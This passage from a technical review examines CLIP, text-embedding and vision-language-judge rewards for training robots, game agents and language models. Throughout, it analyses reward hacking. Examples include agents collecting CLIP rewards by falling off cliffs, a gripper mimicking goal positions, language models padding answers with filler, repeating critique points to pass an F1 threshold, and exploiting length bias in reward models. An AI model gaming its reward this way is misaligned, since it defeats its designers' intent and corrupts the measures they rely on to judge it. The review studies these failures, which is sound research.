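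They used α = 0 for the eight poses. On kneeling, regularisation made CLIP's scores agree better with human labels, especially for smaller versions of CLIP. On the three poses that the robot had not mastered, α = 0.2 made little difference and larger values made the results worse. There is good evidence that regularisation improves the scores on labelled images, but little evidence that it helps an agent learn a task it otherwise can't.

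### Smooth improvement and a sudden jump

Rocamonde and colleagues also used CLIP models of four sizes to train the robot to kneel. The success rate was 0% with the three smaller models and 100% with the largest. Yet the EPIC distance, a different measure of reward quality, improved steadily with model size.

EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) compares two reward functions without training an agent. It first transforms both rewards to cancel certain differences that can't affect which behaviour is best, then computes their correlation ρ over a set of situations. The distance is

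D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

For a goal such as kneeling, ρ is the correlation between CLIP's score and a human label, which is 1 for kneeling and 0 for anything else. D is 0 when the score and the label agree perfectly, 0.71 when they are unrelated and 1 when they are opposites.

The correlation depends on how far the average score of kneeling images is above the average of the others, relative to the overall spread. These averages tend to change gradually as an encoder improves, but an agent looks for the behaviour with the highest score. Suppose a half-crouch scores 0.02 higher than kneeling with the smallest CLIP model, 0.01 higher with the next, 0.001 higher with the third and 0.01 lower with the largest. The correlation might improve a little each time, but a well-trained agent would switch from crouching to kneeling only with the largest model. Rocamonde and colleagues don't establish what caused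 the jump, but a change of ranking like this would produce one.

The claim in their appendix that the quality of the best behaviour under a CLIP reward depends entirely on ρ is too strong. For example, out of 1,000 situations, 500 might show the goal and score 0.30, 499 might not show it and score 0.20, and one might not show it but score 0.35. The correlation ρ is then 0.996 and the EPIC distance about 0.05, both nearly perfect, but an agent that can reach every situation will still go to the wrong one that scores 0.35.

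The team took the images from a training run with the largest CLIP, so the set may contain few of the poses that agents found when they trained on the smaller models.

### A gripper that never touches the handle

*FuRL* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested the same kind of reward on ten simulated robot-arm tasks, such as pressing a button and opening a drawer. With similarity as the only reward, the success rate was 0% on all ten, with or without regularisation.

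In the door-opening task, the arm moved its gripper to where it would be after opening the door, without touching the handle. In a window-closing task, it hovered near the window. The arm reproduced the part of the final picture it could control most easily, its own position, and left the door and window as they were.

This is compatible with the kneeling result. Kneeling only requires the robot to position its own body, whereas opening a door requires it to move another object. The set-ups also differ. Fu and colleagues trained for only 1 million steps and mainly used LIV, an image–text encoder made for robotics, whereas kneeling required the largest CLIP model.

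They then used similarity as a supplement to a true reward:

reward = (1 if the task succeeds, otherwise 0) + 0.05 × similarity

With the success reward alone, the arm completed the ten tasks 37% of the time on average. Adding LIV similarity lowered this to 28%, and adding CLIP similarity gave 38%. Extra guidance that seems harmless can therefore keep an agent from ever succeeding.

Their remedy changes both the embeddings and the exploration. Two small networks, placed on top of the frozen image and text encoders, learn from the arm's own attempts by minimising

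max(0, r(failed) − r(successful) + δ)

where r is the similarity of an image from a failed or a successful attempt, and δ is a required margin. The networks also learn to score later images in a successful attempt above earlier ones. None of this can start until the arm has succeeded at least once, so a second agent, which ignores similarity and learns only from the success reward, takes turns controlling the arm. The full method, which also uses a picture of the goal, reached 76%. Without that picture it reached 70%. In both versions, though, the true reward supplies the information that corrects the similarity score, and a designer who turned to CLIP because no true reward existed can't do this.

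### No reward hacking within the training budget

Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, got better results at Google DeepMind with a different formula. Their reward compares the goal with other tasks that the agent could have done:

p = exp(s · g/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s · gⱼ/τ)

reward = 1 if p > β, otherwise 0

Here the gⱼ, which include g, are the embeddings of a fixed set of task descriptions. The parameter τ controls how sharply differences count, and β is a threshold. The episode ends as soon as the agent earns the reward.

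The fraction cancels anything that raises an image's similarity to every text by the same amount. With ten tasks and τ = 0.01, an image that scores 0.30 for the goal and 0.25 for each of the other tasks gets p = 0.94, and so does an image that scores 0.60 and 0.55. If the goal's lead shrinks to 0.02, p falls to 0.45. An image can earn the reward by mistake only if it resembles the goal more than it resembles the alternatives. This protects against confusing the tasks in the set with one another, but not against confusing the goal with a similar outcome that isn't in the set.

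Baumli and colleagues trained agents to find, lift and place objects in a simulated house, and to open apps on a simulated Android phone. The agents never received the true reward, but the team recorded it and found that it rose along with the CLIP reward, although a gap between the two remained. Larger image encoders recognised success more accurately on recorded attempts and produced better agents. CLIP learned from captions, which usually describe pictures, and describing the goal as a screenshot of the app on Android worked better than giving a command to open it.

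The team reports no reward hacking "within the training budget". They mean that the true reward never dropped while the CLIP reward kept rising.

### Agents that did better without CLIP

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, reached a much more negative conclusion. They used three games: Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari adventure where progress requires long sequences of well-timed moves; Minigrid, where the agent touches objects in a given order; and Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft. A written walkthrough divided each game into instructions, and CLIP, fine-tuned on expert play, scored how well the agent was following the current one.

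First they checked the scores on altered examples. They played videos backwards, put "do not" in front of instructions, and joined two videos and their two instructions in opposite orders. They also cut a video short so that it covered only the first of two instructions. The similarity scores stayed high even though the videos no longer fulfilled the instructions. Trouble with "not" was expected given CLIP's results on negated captions, but the fine-tuning data had included similar altered pairs as mismatches.

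They then trained agents, all of which received the game's own rare rewards. Some also received a CLIP reward or an exploration bonus for reaching situations they hadn't seen before. The scores below combine the success rates on the individual instructions. Huang and colleagues proposed the binary reward themselves.

| Extra reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
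| Exploration bonus | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| CLIP, latest frame | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| CLIP, several frames | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| CLIP, latest frame, binary | 0.137 | 31.2 | 10.7 |
| CLIP, latest frame, binary with frequency penalty | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| The same plus exploration bonus | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

The two ordinary CLIP rewards did worse than the exploration bonus in every game, and no better than having no extra reward. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents collected CLIP rewards across large areas of the map, even for falling off cliffs. They tended to repeat easy rewarded actions, such as walking in a certain direction, instead of attempting a difficult jump.

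Crafter is the least convincing case. The agents did badly, even though about 98% of the held-out examples that CLIP marked as successes really were successes. But some of their poor performance had nothing to do with CLIP, because the walkthrough had no instructions for dealing with zombie attacks.

### Why false positives might hurt more

A false positive rewards an agent that hasn't followed the instruction, and a false negative withholds a reward that the agent has earned. Huang and colleagues argue that false positives do more damage. They treat the CLIP reward as an estimate h(s) of how much reward the agent can still expect from situation s. Following earlier work on such estimates, they bound the harm that a bad estimate can do by a quantity proportional to

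B₁ + B₂

B₁ adds up how far h falls below the true value in the situations that an ideal agent would visit. B₂ adds up how far h exceeds the best achievable value in the situations that the actual agent visits. Both sums give less weight to later steps. If h never exceeds the best achievable value, B₂ is zero or negative and only B₁ matters. If h is too high somewhere, the agent is drawn there more often, which increases B₂ and can be self-reinforcing, but a false negative does not attract the agent in this way.

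The argument is sensible, but it compares upper limits on the harm, and a higher limit doesn't prove that more harm occurs. An experiment with simulated errors is more persuasive. In Montezuma's Revenge, the team built artificial rewards without CLIP, using the agent's position read directly from the game. An agent with an exploration bonus got through the first three rooms in every run, and adding a perfect reward for each instruction helped it learn faster. When the artificial reward also included a small reward for coming near each target, success fell to 73%. When it ignored the order of the instructions, success fell to 17%, and the agent kept heading for the exit, as the last instruction said, without the key that opens it.

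In a second comparison of the two kinds of error, false positives again did more damage than false negatives. But the comparison was uneven, because one case removed a given percentage of the correct rewards, while the other scattered small false rewards over the same percentage of the whole map, which probably affects many more places.

The binary reward aims to cut false positives. It pays once, when similarity passes a high threshold:

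reward = max(0, [1 if similarity ≥ q, otherwise 0] − f)

The threshold q comes from the scores of known correct examples, and f is how often the agent's recent behaviour passed the threshold for that instruction. If the agent's behaviour keeps passing the CLIP threshold for climbing a ladder, the reward for climbing ladders shrinks. This was counterproductive in Crafter, where survival requires eating and drinking repeatedly.

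The binary reward combined with the exploration bonus clearly beat the bonus alone in Montezuma's Revenge. In Minigrid the gain was only about two points, and in Crafter the combination did far worse than the bonus alone. So the remedy fairly often makes CLIP less harmful, but it makes CLIP clearly useful in only one of the three games. Because q depends only on correct examples, it doesn't directly limit how many incorrect ones pass.

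### What explains the difference

Part of the disagreement between Baumli and colleagues and Huang and colleagues comes from what they measured. An agent that gets stuck at the start never performs well, so it can fail completely without showing the decline that Baumli and colleagues were looking for. The comparison with exploration also differs. Huang's agents received the game's own reward as well, so exploring could lead them to the goal. Baumli's agents had only CLIP as a source of information about the goal, so an exploration bonus couldn't have replaced it.

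Training length doesn't explain the poor results. Huang's agents had problems within 1 million frames in two games and 8 million in Montezuma's Revenge, while the humanoid trained for 10 million steps and still knelt as intended. But longer training might have uncovered an exploit in the runs that went well, which limits what we can conclude from them.

The task horizon, the number of steps and sub-tasks between the start and the goal, probably matters most. A single image can show whether a robot is kneeling or an app is open, but not whether the agent fetched the key before going to the door. The artificial rewards isolate this effect, since ignoring the order of the instructions was enough to reduce success to 17%. But task length can't explain every failure, because the robot arm failed to open a door, a short task whose success is visible in a single image.

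The thresholded reward explains some of the remaining difference. Making the CLIP reward binary more than doubled the score in Minigrid but had no effect in Montezuma's Revenge. Baumli's version also protects against mistaken rewards by comparing the task with other tasks and by ending the episode, which stops an agent from collecting the same mistaken reward repeatedly. Running that version on Huang's games would show how much these two protections matter.

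Graphics are a fourth possible explanation. Huang and colleagues attribute many of CLIP's errors in Minigrid to its abstract shapes, and more realistic textures had a very large effect on the kneeling robot.

### Similarity as a progress signal

More recent work often uses CLIP as a hint alongside another reward. Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Zero*, compute a progress score

Φ = 0.7 · cos(image, goal text) − 0.3 · cos(image, first image)

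The second term penalises an image for resembling the start of the episode. A separate bonus is meant to switch on near completion, when Φ approaches a threshold.

The penalty creates a loophole. Suppose real progress raises the similarity to the goal text from 0.22 to 0.28, which adds 0.042 to Φ. Knocking over the furniture might lower the similarity to the first image from 1 to 0.8, which adds 0.06. These numbers are invented, but similarities between images and texts usually vary within a narrow range, so a disruptive agent could plausibly receive more reward than a successful one.

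The bonus may also have been nearly inactive. Its suggested threshold is 0.7, but with a typical similarity of 0.25 to the text and 0.9 to the first image, Φ is about −0.1, so the bonus is less than a thousandth of its full size. If the team applied that threshold to unscaled CLIP scores, almost all of the benefit must have come from the rest of the reward.

Zhang and colleagues tested Φ on 24 images from six successful episodes, taken at four stages of completion. Φ rose, as it should, in 13 of the 18 steps from one stage to the next. The best alternative, which had a model describe each image in words and then compared text, got 12. CLIP was about 400 times faster, which matters because an agent needs the reward millions of times.

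All six episodes also had a higher score at the end than at the start. The penalty makes this likely, because the first image has a similarity of exactly 1 to itself and so gets the largest possible deduction. Every episode in the test was a success, so the test can't show whether Φ also rises during failures. CLIP did worst on fine tasks such as inserting a peg only about seven pixels long.

The team then added the signal to hand-written rewards. A simulated four-legged robot learning to walk to a target succeeded more often over 2 million training steps with the combined reward than with the hand-written reward alone. This supports using CLIP as a supplement where a good reward already exists, but provides little evidence about using CLIP as the objective itself.

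### Judges that read the video

A generative vision-language model can replace the similarity score. It takes the instruction and a video of the robot, and outputs a word or a number. Because it processes the images and text together instead of comparing two finished embeddings, it could in principle detect a wrong order or an untouched handle.

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) tested 22 such models on 2,831 real-robot videos with human-checked progress scores from 1 to 5. No model did well across all tasks. This is partly because collections of robot videos contain mostly successes, so the team created examples of failure to train on. They paired a successful video with an instruction that the robot had not followed, or cut the video off before the end. Two fairly small models trained on this data gave more accurate rewards than much larger general models. A real robot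 trained with rewards from the larger of the two did better than with rewards from Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, but not as well as with human rewards.

In a preliminary simulation, Lee and colleagues found that a learned binary reward worked significantly worse than a learned progress score. This seems to conflict with Huang's advice to make rewards binary. The difference may be due to how often the agent receives a reward. Lee's judge gives one score per episode, so an accurate judge always scores a half-finished task lower than a finished one. Huang's original CLIP setup gave rewards at every step until their total reached a cap, then moved on to the next instruction. An agent could therefore get full credit for an instruction by staying in a situation that only partly fulfilled it. Partial credit is probably safe as long as an agent can't keep collecting it.

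The simulation also compared judges of different quality, training agents until they stopped improving. More accurate judges produced better agents, with a correlation of 0.83. This suggests that tests on recorded videos can help designers choose a reward model. But the agents had little room to exploit the judges' errors, because they started from a policy learned from demonstrations. As Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) explain in *VLAW*, the training algorithm adjusts only the random noise that this policy turns into actions. The agent can choose among behaviors the policy can already produce, but can't easily develop a new one that exploits the judge's errors.

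Generative judges also produce false positives. Guo and colleagues used a version of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL to decide whether a robot had completed tasks such as stacking blocks or wiping a whiteboard. They checked it on 40 videos they had labelled by hand. When they asked for a plain yes or no, the judge accepted 8 of the 18 failures and rejected 7 of the 22 successes. They then accepted a video only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8, which removed many of the false positives.

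The videos were another source of error. To save time on the real robot, the team generated most of the practice attempts with a world model, a network that predicts what the cameras would show after each action. When trained only on expert demonstrations, the network showed 11 of 20 failed interactions as successes. After it was also trained on the robot's own attempts, including failures, it made this mistake in 1 of 20. Without this additional training, even a perfect judge would have approved attempts that would have failed in reality.

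The robot learned by imitating the approved attempts. After two rounds, its average success rate on five real tasks rose from 46% to 87%, compared with 75% for a robot that imitated only its real successes. This is a solid result, but imitating filtered attempts exploits the judge's errors much less than millions of steps of reinforcement learning would.

### The same video, scored 1 and 5

Similarity rewards depend on how the goal is worded, and so do the scores that generative judges give. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) kept each robot video fixed and reworded the instruction. In one example, a judge gave a video 1 out of 5 when the instruction was to pick up a radish and then place it in a pink bowl, but 5 when the instruction was reworded to begin with "After picking radish".

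The benchmark has 2,390 videos and 21,673 rewordings. Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2 checked each rewording, and the team discarded it if any of them flagged a change in meaning. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were also among the judges tested. The table shows the share of videos that a judge failed (a score of 1 or 2) under one wording and passed (4 or 5) under another.

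| Judge | Synonyms | Action reworded as end state, or the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 48% | 61% |
| GPT-5.1 | 15% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 27% | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5% | 16% |
| RoboReward, smaller model | 3% | 9% |
| RoboReward, larger model | 3% | 11% |

These figures count a video if even one of its roughly nine rewordings produces a contradiction, so they overstate how often a single rewording changes the verdict. For GPT-5.1, a single rewording of the harder kind changed the verdict 10% of the time. Larger models and models that reason before answering were not reliably more consistent. Stronger general models are now available and may do better.

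The specialised RoboReward models were much steadier, and their scores were closest to the human ones. However, they were trained on the training split of a dataset, and Jeung and colleagues built the benchmark from its test split, which gave them an advantage. They might not be as steady on unfamiliar robots and tasks.

Jeung and colleagues also had judges pick the best of several recorded attempts. Among judges with similar average error, those that contradicted themselves less picked better attempts. Average accuracy on one standard wording therefore doesn't capture a judge's consistency, which matters when selecting for high scores.

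These experiments apply only limited optimization pressure to the new judges. Jeung's test selected among existing recordings, Guo's robot trained for two rounds, and Lee's simulated agents stayed close to a policy learned from demonstrations. A harder test would train an agent from scratch against one of these judges for tens of millions of steps and measure success separately to see whether real performance eventually falls.

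## Language models trained and judged by text similarity

A language model's output is text, so a designer can compare it directly with a reference answer, which might come from an expert, a stronger model or a popular post. This avoids the gap between image and text embeddings, which matters for robot rewards that compare a picture with a sentence.

### From two texts to a reward

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, used such a reward to improve Qwen3-4B, a small Alibaba model, at Tibetan–Chinese translation and at writing Tibetan headlines. With y for the model's output, y* for the reference and f for the text encoder, the reward is

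s = cos(f(y), f(y*))

R_sim = 0 if s ≤ τ, otherwise (s − τ)/(1 − τ)

R = 1.5 R_sim + R_lang

R_lang is 1 if the output stays in one language and 0 if it mixes languages. The threshold τ corresponds to the similarity the model reaches after a short round of ordinary training on examples. For translation, that similarity averaged 0.56, so this example uses τ = 0.56. An output in one language with a cosine of 0.78 then has R_sim = 0.22/0.44 = 0.5 and a total reward of 1.75. An output in one language with a cosine of 0.50 has R_sim = 0 and R_lang = 1.

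The language check is only a bonus in this formula, although the team calls it a hard constraint. A mixed-language output with a cosine of 0.90 would earn 1.16, more than the poor but consistent output.

The training algorithm, GRPO, samples several outputs for each prompt and converts each reward r into

(r − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Multiplying all the rewards by the same factor changes nothing by itself. The rescaling matters because it sets how much similarity counts relative to the language bonus. The threshold removes all differences between outputs that score below τ.

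Another version subtracts a baseline. Pappone, Lazzaroni and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping Explanations*, trained a model to explain the answers to Italian medical-school entrance questions. Explanations tend to have similar embeddings whatever their subject, so the team subtracted the similarity to an average embedding b:

R = 4 [cos(v, g) − cos(v, b)]

where v is the embedding of the model's explanation and g that of an expert's. If all three vectors have length 1, this equals 4 v · (g − b), which is a projection onto a difference direction. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) uses the same formula with a factor of 2 to train a model to write consensus statements that keep their meaning under prompt-injection attacks (instructions hidden in the input).

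The expert's text doesn't get the highest possible reward under this formula. If g and b have a cosine of 0.8, repeating the expert's explanation exactly gets a reward of 4 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.8, while a vector pointing along g − b would get 4 × √0.4, or about 2.5. Pappone and colleagues report rewards mostly between 0 and 1, well below that maximum, but a stronger optimiser could increase its reward by moving past the reference.

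### When one word reverses the meaning

"Take the tablets with food" and "Do not take the tablets with food" share almost all their words, as do instructions to take 5 mg and 50 mg. Many encoders average the vectors of a text's tokens, which helps explain why such changes have little effect on the cosine. If the token vectors are all perpendicular and equal in length, replacing one of n tokens gives a cosine of (n − 1)/n between the original and changed texts, or 0.90 for ten tokens and 0.98 for fifty. Real encoders adjust each token's vector to its context, so a "not" can have a larger effect, but in the earlier tests, long captions that differed in one detail still had an average cosine of 0.97.

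Under the reward above, with τ = 0.56, such a cosine gives an R_sim of 0.93. A correct paraphrase in quite different words might have a cosine of 0.85 and get 0.66, so the optimiser would favour the answer with the error.

*Reinforced Fast Weights via Next-Sequence Prediction* (2026) gives a more encouraging example. Its method rewards a model when the activations for its continuation of a text resemble those for the true continuation. For the true ending "loved every minute of it", the ending "enjoyed every minute of it" scored 0.961 and "would not recommend it at" scored 0.463. But the second ending also shares almost no words with the true one, so "hated every minute of it" would be a better test.

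### What the training studies measured

A similarity score that rises during training shows only that the optimiser works. To find out whether the outputs improved, someone has to measure something else. Besides the Tibetan and Italian studies, four others train language models on text similarity:

- Mellgren, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2025), in *Training Language Models to Use Prolog as a Tool*, rewarded programs in the logic language Prolog for resembling reference programs.
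- Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, compared several rewards for long answers to open questions.
- Plashchinsky (2025), in *Parent-Guided Semantic Reward Model (PGSRM)*, rewarded a small "child" model for resembling the answers of a larger "parent".
- Krishnan and Evans (2025), in *RLNVR*, rewarded social-media posts for resembling posts that had done well on Bluesky.

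| Study | Model trained | Source of the embeddings | Compared with | Measured besides similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | A Tibetan–Chinese sentence encoder | Supervised fine-tuning | Word overlap, GPT-5.2's preferences, Chinese reading comprehension |
| Pappone and colleagues | An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model tuned for Italian | Qwen3-0.6B | Word-overlap and model-judge rewards | Preferences of three outside models, accuracy |
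| Mellgren and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | The same training without similarity | Correct answers, program structure |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 1.5B and 3B | BERTScore | The untrained models, other rewards | GPT-4's ratings, human ratings |
| Plashchinsky | GPT-2, two sizes | Numberbatch, text-embedding-3-large | A reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 otherwise | Nothing about quality |
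| Krishnan and Evans | Qwen2.5-0.5B | all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | The untrained model | Informal ratings on six prompts |

### Studies with little or no outside check

PGSRM's reward is max(0, cos)^α, where a larger α favours near-perfect matches. The parent, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, supplied the references for five tasks, including naming the opposite of an adjective and copying a sentence. Plashchinsky reports that the reward rose on all five, while the binary reward stayed near zero because the child almost never produced an exact match. Plashchinsky otherwise measured only how random the child's outputs were and how fast the child was changing.

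The similarity rewards leave open whether the child learned the intended tasks. In the antonym task the reward reached 0.7 to 0.8, but word embeddings often place opposites such as "hot" and "cold" close together, so a child that repeated the adjective might also have earned a fairly high reward. In the copying task the reward ended between 0.6 and 0.8. An exact copy earns 1 whatever the value of α, so many of the outputs can't have been exact copies, though Plashchinsky describes the result as a robust copying strategy. When the child had to turn a positive sentence into a negative one, the reward jumped to about 0.4 and the outputs lost nearly all their randomness, which would be consistent with the child using one template for every answer. Plashchinsky acknowledges that templated answers could score well. The study already had a program that checked answers for the binary baseline, and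 running it on the similarity-trained models would have answered much of this question.

For RLNVR, Krishnan and Evans gave each successful post a weight w between 0 and 1, based on its reposts, replies and likes relative to what its author usually got. The reward for a new post y was the best weighted match among the old posts y′:

R = max over y′ of cos(y, y′) · w(y′)

After about 100 steps of the first run, the model wrote the same post eight times in every group, consisting of the article's title and a link. Krishnan and Evans call this reward hacking, but the sample rewards they give don't rise, averaging 0.36 both in the productive early phase and when the outputs began to converge. A simpler explanation is that identical outputs get identical rewards, which leaves GRPO no differences to learn from, so the model keeps writing the same post.

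A penalty for similar outputs led the model to repeat phrases within a post. When several penalties combined to outweigh the reward, the model began to output its own instructions. After Krishnan and Evans reduced the penalties, the trained model wrote better-formatted posts than the original on six test prompts. They describe those results as preliminary and haven't yet measured how people on Bluesky respond to the posts.

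### Studies in which independent measures improved

Pappone and colleagues had three outside models compare explanations without being told which system wrote them, then converted the results into Elo ratings. The model trained on embedding similarity scored 1554, compared with 1507 for the model trained on ROUGE (a measure of word overlap with the reference), 1481 for the model trained on a reward from a language-model judge, and 1467 for the starting model. Based on these ratings, the similarity-trained model should win about 60% of comparisons with the judge-trained one.

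This is the best evidence in favour of text-similarity rewards, but the advantage is limited to the explanations. Accuracy rose from 46.5% to 58% with all three rewards, and training also included a separate reward for correct answers in each case. The optimisation pressure was also moderate, with 1,000 training steps and a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

In the Tibetan study, similarity for translation rose from 0.56 to 0.72, and BLEU, another measure of word overlap, rose from 0.40 to 0.45. But supervised fine-tuning on the same data, which trains the model to reproduce the references token by token, reached a similarity of 0.83 and a BLEU of 0.60. GPT-5.2 rated the fine-tuned model's translations better 59% of the time and the similarity-trained model's better 34% of the time. For headlines, the fine-tuned model was slightly ahead on similarity, 0.650 against 0.640, but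 GPT-5.2 rated the similarity-trained model's output better 51% of the time and the fine-tuned model's better 35% of the time.

The model trained to maximise similarity thus scored lower on it than a model trained on a different objective. Zhang and colleagues optimised the score only lightly, running reinforcement learning for one pass through the data with a learning rate 40 times lower than in supervised fine-tuning. The small updates could also explain why this model kept more of its Chinese reading ability, with a score of 47.0 against 41.8, which the team attributes to the reward.

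The team added the language bonus because the model often mixed Tibetan and Chinese without it. The mixing could well be an exploit of the similarity reward, since a bilingual encoder gives similar vectors to a phrase in either language. The only result they report without the bonus, for a reward that combined similarity with BLEU, is inconclusive. Similarity fell from 0.56 to 0.23 in that run, which looks more like failed training than an exploit that raised the score.

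### Studies in which quality fell

Li and colleagues found the clearest decline. One of their rewards was BERTScore, the token-matching measure from the DDPO experiments. GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 5.

| Reward | 1.5B model | 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 3.21 | 3.59 |
| BERTScore | 2.47 | 3.49 |
| ROUGE-L (word overlap) | 2.62 | 3.37 |
| PrefBERT (learned from human ratings) | 3.74 | 3.98 |
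| GRM-LLaMA-3B (a preference reward model) | 3.79 | 3.99 |

For the smaller model, the share of answers rated 4 or 5 fell from 39% to 6.5% after training on BERTScore. Human raters also preferred the models trained with PrefBERT to those trained on the two older measures.

The low ratings may be due mainly to the references rather than the embeddings. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned the same models to imitate the references directly, the ratings were even lower for the larger model (2.59) and about as low for the smaller one (2.57). Many of the references came from Reddit users or an older OpenAI model, and GPT-4 apparently preferred what the Qwen models wrote on their own. Rewarding a model for resembling mediocre answers can lower the quality of its writing even if the encoder measures resemblance perfectly.

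The Prolog study allows a more direct comparison, because Mellgren and colleagues ran each program and checked its answer to a school maths problem. Their similarity reward was

S = ½ (cosine between the programs + share of the reference's predicate names that reappear)

reward = max(0.5, 2S)

The table compares training with and without this reward under four system prompts. The model had one attempt at each of 375 problems. A program counts as symbolic if it has at least one predicate of its own and one arithmetic constraint. Predicates are roughly Prolog's named facts and rules.

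| System prompt | Similarity | Correct answers | Symbolic programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 3.2 → 17.6 | 77.9% → 80.3% | 0.0% → 0.3% |
| Structured layout | 5.6 → 29.1 | 85.3% → 73.6% | 1.1% → 3.2% |
| Every number as a named predicate | 31.2 → 33.3 | 34.4% → 33.1% | 49.6% → 46.4% |
| Self-review | 1.6 → 4.5 | 74.4% → 79.7% | 0.8% → 0.0% |

(Nearly all the similarity figures are whole multiples of 1/375, so they probably count programs above some cut-off instead of averaging a cosine.)

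With the structured prompt, similarity rose about fivefold while accuracy fell by almost 12 points. That drop is too large to be chance variation among 375 problems, but a second training run might give a different result. With the other prompts, accuracy rose slightly or hardly changed.

Mellgren and colleagues see the main case of reward hacking in the model trained without the similarity reward, which worked out the answer in ordinary English and then wrote a trivial program that stated it, such as one that just sets C to 10. They added the similarity reward to encourage real Prolog reasoning, and they interpret the lost accuracy as a tradeoff. But the reward mostly increased textual resemblance here and hardly changed the share of symbolic programs. With the structured prompt, that share rose to 67% only when they added further rewards that directly counted predicates and constraints.

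*Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) describes a simpler exploit. A model rewarded for correct and varied answers to maths problems learned to answer correctly and then add random text, which counted as variety. To exclude irrelevant text, the researchers multiplied the variety reward by the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the problem and the response, but the model switched to filler superficially related to the problem.

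These studies are weak evidence that optimising text similarity makes outputs worse. They show one large decline that poor references may explain, a decline under one of four prompts in the Prolog study, and one exploit described through examples. They are equally weak evidence that it is safe, because none tracks similarity and independent quality through a long training run to find where the two diverge, as Gao and colleagues did for reward models.

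### Rewards in which a language model compares the texts

Some rewards called "similarity" come from a language model that reads a text and a reference and judges how well they match, without using embeddings. Results from these rewards show how an optimiser exploits a comparison with a reference, but they aren't evidence about directions in embedding space.

In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to choose the better of two answers and write critiques justifying the choice. A correct choice earned a bonus if its critique matched a human's. GPT-5-mini judged the match by extracting and comparing the main points of both critiques.

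The team first used recall, the share of the human's points that also appear in the model's critique. The model learned to list a great many criticisms, since an extra one can never lower recall. They switched to F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of the model's points that match:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This reward beat training on correct choices alone, but in long runs the model began to repeat identical critiques. The bonus required an F1 above 0.5. For example, if the human made two points and the model makes two, one of which matches, then precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5 and there is no bonus. If the model repeats the matching point eight more times and the judge counts every copy, precision rises to 0.9 and F1 to 0.64, and the model gets the bonus without making a new point. In these runs, the similarity reward rose while the reward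 for choosing the better answer fell, a pattern that is hard to find in the embedding studies. The team responded by telling the judge to check for repetition first.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Nvidia, reports better results with code repairs. The team asked another model, Kimi-Dev-72B, whether a proposed fix was equivalent to the human one, and used the probability it gave to "YES" as the reward. Unreadable fixes scored −1, and fixes that changed nothing scored 0. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixes to real software by running them, success rates rose by 3.5 to 5.6 percentage points across three models.

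### The last layer of a reward model

Ordinary reward models, which learn from people's choices between answers, also score along a direction. The network reads the prompt and answer together and produces a vector h, and the last layer computes

reward = w · h(prompt, answer)

This is the same form as a probe's score. The usual training loss for a preferred answer A and a rejected answer B is

−log σ( w · (h_A − h_B) )

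where σ turns any number into a probability. Training therefore looks for a direction along which preferred answers lie further than rejected ones, and usually adjusts the rest of the network to make such a direction easier to find. Unlike a similarity reward, this needs no reference answer, and w is the same for every prompt.

The loss does not restrict w to quality, so any feature that preferred answers tend to have more of, such as length, can contribute to it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reward equals quality plus 0.2 for every hundred words. If the answers in the training data differ by about 50 words, length shifts the score by 0.1 and rarely changes which answer scores higher. But an optimiser that adds 500 words raises the score by a full point, as much as a large improvement in quality would.

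Li and colleagues found that models trained with GRM-LLaMA-3B wrote long, wordy answers. They suspect this inflated the models' ratings, because GPT-4 also tends to rate long answers higher. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) cites further evidence that reward models overrate long answers regardless of quality.

PrefBERT combines the two approaches. It takes the reference and the answer as one text and computes σ(w · h + b), with w and b fitted to 19,000 examples rated from 1 to 5. It therefore learns which differences from a reference matter, whereas a cosine treats every direction in the embedding space alike. It has about a twentieth of GRM-LLaMA-3B's parameters but produced nearly the same ratings and more concise answers.

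### Embeddings or a generative judge

Embeddings are clearly cheaper than a language model judge. Zhang and colleagues' translation run used about 90,000 prompts with eight outputs each, or 720,000 comparisons. At an assumed 500 tokens per comparison, that is 360 million tokens. At the prices Wang and colleagues list, those tokens would cost $720 with GPT-5-mini ($2 per million) or $5,400 with Gemini 2.5 Pro ($15 per million). Computing an embedding takes one pass through a network small enough to run on the training machine.

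A frozen encoder also gives the same text the same score every time, whereas a generative judge can give a different verdict when someone rewords the question, as the robot-video judges did. In the Italian study, ratings for the model trained with a generative judge also varied more from run to run.

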